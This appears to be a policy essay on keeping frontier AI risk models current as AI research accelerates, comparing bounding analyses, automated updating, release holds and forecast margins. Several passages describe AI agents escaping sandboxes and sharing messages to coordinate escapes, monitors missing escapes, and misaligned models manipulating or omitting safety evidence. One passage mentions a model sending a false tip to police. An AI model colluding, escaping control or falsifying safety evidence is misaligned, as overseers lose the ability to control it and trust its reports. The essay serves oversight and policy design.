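The published estimate of the speed-up in AI research rose quickly in the autumn. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, cites estimates of at least 1.5 from the Opus 5.5 system card in late September, about 1.7 from the Haiku card and about 1.9 from METR. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI improving itself.) Some of the rise came from adding unreleased models to the data, so research didn't necessarily speed up by a quarter in six weeks.

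The August rating went out of date, but it was also misleading from the start. "Not yet" suggested that Anthropic knew the true value was below the threshold, even though the uncertainty was too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. More frequent reports with the same wording would not have fixed this.

In early November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, explaining that it based this on expected progress rather than on what it had observed in current models. A trigger based on releases could have missed this, because a company can change its expectations without releasing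 anything.

The basis for the decision may later affect whether Anthropic must get a full external review. Its policy requires one when a significantly redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic met the threshold only because of models it expects to build, it could argue that no current model is highly capable and that the review isn't required yet. That would be odd, because it would exempt the models that are producing the acceleration.

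The acceleration also shortens the useful life of every report. If models improve twice as fast as before, they change as much in 113 days as they used to in 226, and as much in six months as they used to in a year.

### One analysis for a family of models

A developer can avoid a new analysis for every release by analysing a family of models at once. In a bounding analysis, the analyst gives each input its worst value within stated limits. If the resulting risk is acceptable, it is acceptable for every system that stays inside those limits. Anthropic's policy allows for this approach in its recommendations for the industry, and the company's 2025 pilot report claimed to cover future models within a set scope.

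A risk analysis that covers any model within set limits can already apply on the day a new model comes out. Staff only have to confirm that the model is within the limits, which is much quicker than estimating the risk again. Outside reviewers can also spend months on the analysis, because it will still be in force when they finish.

The difficulty is choosing the limits. Here are two sets for the invented company with the AI agents.

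| Input | Current estimate | Narrow limits | Wide limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours a year | 50 million | 60 million | 100 million |
| Forbidden attempts per million agent-hours | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Containment fails | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Monitoring misses the escape | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Response comes too late | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Serious events a year | 0.1 | 0.32 | 5 |

The wide limits might hold for many releases, but the company would have to defend a risk of five serious events a year. That is 50 times its current estimate, because the pessimistic assumptions behind the limits multiply together. The narrow limits give a risk of about one event every three years, but the company would exceed them as soon as its product became popular.

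A limit on capability is even harder to set, because it requires measuring whether a new model exceeds it, and many of the tests are now too easy for the best models. It can also go out of date quickly. The February argument covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but not Mythos Preview, which came out within about two months.

Bounding probably works best for models well behind the frontier. Even then, the bounds have to cover the model's tools and access as well as its skill. Claude Haiku 4.5 was far weaker than the models in Anthropic's main analysis, but it still sent a false murder tip to the police because someone had let it act on live websites.

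### Letting software update the estimate

Software can also do some of the updating, in what researchers call a dynamic safety case. Suppose a safety case includes the claim that a filter misses at most 2% of dangerous test requests, and the developer links that claim to a nightly test. If the miss rate reaches 3%, the software marks the claim and every conclusion that depends on it as unsupported.

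Lee and colleagues build on earlier proposals of this kind. They propose updates after each round of testing, which a program called a builder would make. A second program, the validator, would help outside assessors check that the evidence is authentic and the controls still work. The paper also includes a reusable pattern of argument for systems that keep changing, covering updates and redeployment. Lee and colleagues demonstrate their approach on a government system that evaluates tenders, which is a real use but a much narrower one than an AI company's internal agents.

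Banerjee and Raju support CENTRY, their more ambitious system for continual updating, with mathematical proofs and an illustrative example. The proofs cover how long CENTRY takes to detect a problem, how often it raises false alarms and whether total risk stays within a budget. Each proof depends on stated assumptions, so a developer would have to check that its own system satisfies them.

CENTRY's budget rule can also allow one risk to exceed its own limit, because it compares the total risk from data, hardware and models with the sum of their three limits. If each limit is 1 and the risks are 0.2, 0.2 and 2.5, the total of 2.9 is within the budget of 3, although the model's risk is two and a half times its own limit. A developer would need to enforce the separate limits too.

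A more modest method that Banerjee and Raju cite may be more useful at first. It combines many machine-produced labels with a few known to be correct, and raises an alarm when the running rate of harm has probably passed a limit. A developer could use it to track a single input, such as the share of agent sessions with a forbidden action.

### Why a nuclear risk monitor can recalculate at once

A nuclear plant's risk monitor can update its risk estimate as soon as a pump goes out of service because analysts have already included the pump and everything that depends on it in the fault tree.

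Some changes to an AI system are simple to model. If agent-hours double or the filter's miss rate rises, the risk model keeps its structure and a computer can recalculate total risk immediately. Many other changes alter that structure by adding a new path to harm or connecting barriers that used to be separate.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, had found a way to leave one another messages. Suppose ten agents work separately, and each has a 1% chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. The expected number of escapes is 0.1, and the chance that all ten get out is practically zero. If the agents share a message board and any agent that finds a way out tells the others, there is a 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%, chance that at least one finds it and all ten escape. Each agent's own chance of finding the way out is still 1%, so an automatic update of the old risk model would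 produce the same reassuring answer, because the model has no branch for agents that help one another.

Software could flag traffic that fits no branch of the event tree, so analysts would at least know that something is missing. They would still have to work out what the traffic means. Nuclear plants face the same problem when the structure of their risk model changes, as Borssele's overhaul showed, but far less often.

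### AI systems that write the evidence about themselves

Automated updating would probably rely on AI, often the developer's own model, to read logs, classify events and write explanations. Anthropic already uses Claude to search transcripts for incidents, and the August report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment.

thezvi notes that Claude's review raised one of his own concerns: a company that knows how it will measure alignment is likely to manage the measurement. So the model can criticise its developer's argument, which is useful. But a model with something to hide could make the same criticism and leave out a more important one.

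Anthropic's policy lists manipulation of safety evidence among the things a misaligned model inside an AI company might do. It recommends that, once AI does much of the work behind risk assessments, analysts consider carefully whether key evidence is suspect.

Some precautions are fairly easy to take. A developer can store raw logs where its agents can't alter them, have another company's model repeat the analysis, and ask people to check a random sample. The sample has to be large, though. If an AI has misclassified ten out of 1,000 events, a person who checks 50 at random has only a 40% chance of seeing any of the ten. Checking 250 raises this to about 94%. Even then, the person has to recognise the mistake, and no sample of the log will reveal an event that the AI left out.

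### Precise numbers that nobody has reviewed

Very frequent updates can also make an estimate look better founded than it is. The invented company's agents work about 137,000 hours a day and make 2 forbidden attempts per million hours, so on about three days in four they make none. A dashboard of daily rates would usually show zero, and one attempt would raise it to 7.3 per million. Both figures would be accurate but useless for decisions. Averaging over several months fixes this but makes the dashboard slow to show a real change.

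According to Brinsa, the 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for METR's acceleration estimate covers only uncertainty about each model's score. It leaves out the choice of which models to include, which can also change the result a great deal. Software that recalculated the estimate every week would repeat its designers' choice of models each time, so its output could look more stable than the evidence was.

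Nuclear plants deal with this by keeping an approved model of record alongside a working model. An AI developer could similarly publish both the last estimate that outsiders reviewed, with its date, and a provisional estimate with a range. If the two differed greatly, that would be a reason for a new review. I would rather see a developer publish "about 0.1, reviewed in August; probably 0.2 to 0.6 now" than a figure of 0.374 that no outsider has examined.

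### Holding a release until the update is done

A developer can delay a new system until its risk model is updated, rather than rush the update. In November, OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release, and that it asks for safety cases. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Anthropic also delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment.

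Holding a release is the only one of these remedies that puts a current estimate in place before anyone relies on the new system. Under a reporting rule, a late review exposes the public to a risk that nobody has assessed, whereas under a hold it delays the developer, who therefore has a reason to hire more reviewers.

A hold helps only if it gives reviewers enough time to finish their assessment. A fourteen-day hold contains ten business days, which is how long METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for its light evaluation, but the deeper investigation took eleven weeks. It would therefore be safer to end the hold when the reviewers are done than after a fixed period. Anthropic's training delay gives staff time to improve safeguards, but it doesn't by itself oblige anyone to revise a risk model.

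Holds don't help with changes that happen after release, such as growing use or the discovery of an old mistake. They also delay a developer relative to its competitors. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. This is a better argument against long pauses than against a two-week hold. A company that releases a model every five weeks can keep that schedule if it trains the next model during the hold, though each model arrives two weeks later.

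### Forecasting ahead with a margin

A developer knows roughly how long its report will be in use before the next one replaces it, so it can estimate the risk at the end of that period instead of the start. The August report doesn't do this. thezvi notes that it assesses misalignment risk from existing models only, and would have liked a projection.

Suppose each release raises the risk by 15%, releases come every five weeks and a report has to last seven months. About six releases will come out in that time, so the developer should multiply its current estimate by a margin of 1.15^6, or about 2.3. If that higher estimate is still acceptable, a late revision does less harm. If releases came twice as often, the margin would have to be 1.15^12, or about 5.4. Doubling the pace squares the margin, as in Anthropic's example, where it rose from 9 to 81.

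A margin set in advance can fall short because people forecast the pace of progress badly. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. A developer that planned for 1.2 times the old pace would have allowed a margin of about 2.7, half of what it needed at double the pace.

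The pace could also keep rising. Working backwards from METR's estimate, Cotra calculates that for AI to double overall progress without extra computing power, training methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. Those improvements need experiments as well as labour, so in a simple model researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra thinks the true figure may now be about ten, because good ideas get harder to find. Staff at Anthropic put it at about 12 in informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence. If better models speed up researchers further, growth will compound and any margin based on a constant rate will be too small. However, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

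### How the remedies would handle real changes

Most of the changes in this table happened in 2026.

| Change | Bounding analysis | Automated updating | Holding | Forecast with a margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of agents doubles | Breaks a limit, if one covers use | Gives a new total at once | No help after release | Helps if the margin is large enough |
| Mythos Preview is much stronger than Opus 4.6 | Expires | Enters new scores, if the tests still work | Allows a revision before wide use | Probably too small a margin |
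| Agents start sending one another messages | Covers it only if analysts foresaw it | Probably misses it | Helps only if earlier tests reveal it | Little help |
| Contractors' traffic bypasses the filters | No help | Helps only if software tests every route | No help | No help |

The remedies work better together. A developer could use a bounding analysis for minor releases, monitor the limits with software, and hold any model that might exceed them until analysts have rebuilt the risk model. A margin would then cover growth between revisions. These measures would not reliably have exposed the contractor gap, because the risk model was wrong about the system from the start. Finding that error required comparing the risk model with the real traffic.

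### A requirement that an inspector could check

"Keep the risk model up to date" is too vague to enforce. A checkable rule might read as follows.

1. A developer may not let customers or staff use a frontier model under a risk model whose coverage date is more than four months old.
2. The developer logs every configuration change within two working days, with its class and the reason for that class. The log includes changes that the developer considers unimportant.
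3. No change that needs a re-estimate may wait more than 14 days. If the waiting changes could together raise the risk by more than 25%, the developer makes no further change that could raise it until it has dealt with them.
4. One named employee outside the product teams owns the risk model, signs each revision and can stop a release that would breach this rule.
5. After a rebuild, the developer gives the full document to an independent reviewer within a week of finishing it. The reviewer publishes a judgement within 30 days, and the developer labels the estimate provisional until then.

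The numbers are debatable, but they aren't far from current practice. Anthropic could roughly meet the four-month limit by publishing every three months, the shortest interval in its current range. The deadlines for outside review come from Anthropic's own policy, which also bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes close to being the person named as responsible for keeping risk assessments current. But that officer and the chief executive also decide whether an assessment is adequate, so someone else should probably be responsible for updating it.

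Under this rule, the August report would have stayed valid until 15 November. Its new argument about misalignment would have counted as a rebuild. If Anthropic had finished and published the report on the same day, the outside review would have been due by 20 September. Jurkovic and colleagues published their review 30 days after that date.

An inspector could check most of the rule without seeing any trade secrets. The inspector would pick some changes from the engineering records and look for them in the log, as inspectors do at nuclear plants. The inspector should also send test requests to the model through several routes, including those contractors use.

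Outside review would be the hardest part. METR's investigation took about 27 person-weeks, so finishing the same work in 30 days would need six or seven people instead of two or three. A large AI company could easily afford that, but finding the people may be harder because, as Anthropic acknowledges, this kind of review has no well-established organisations or procedures.
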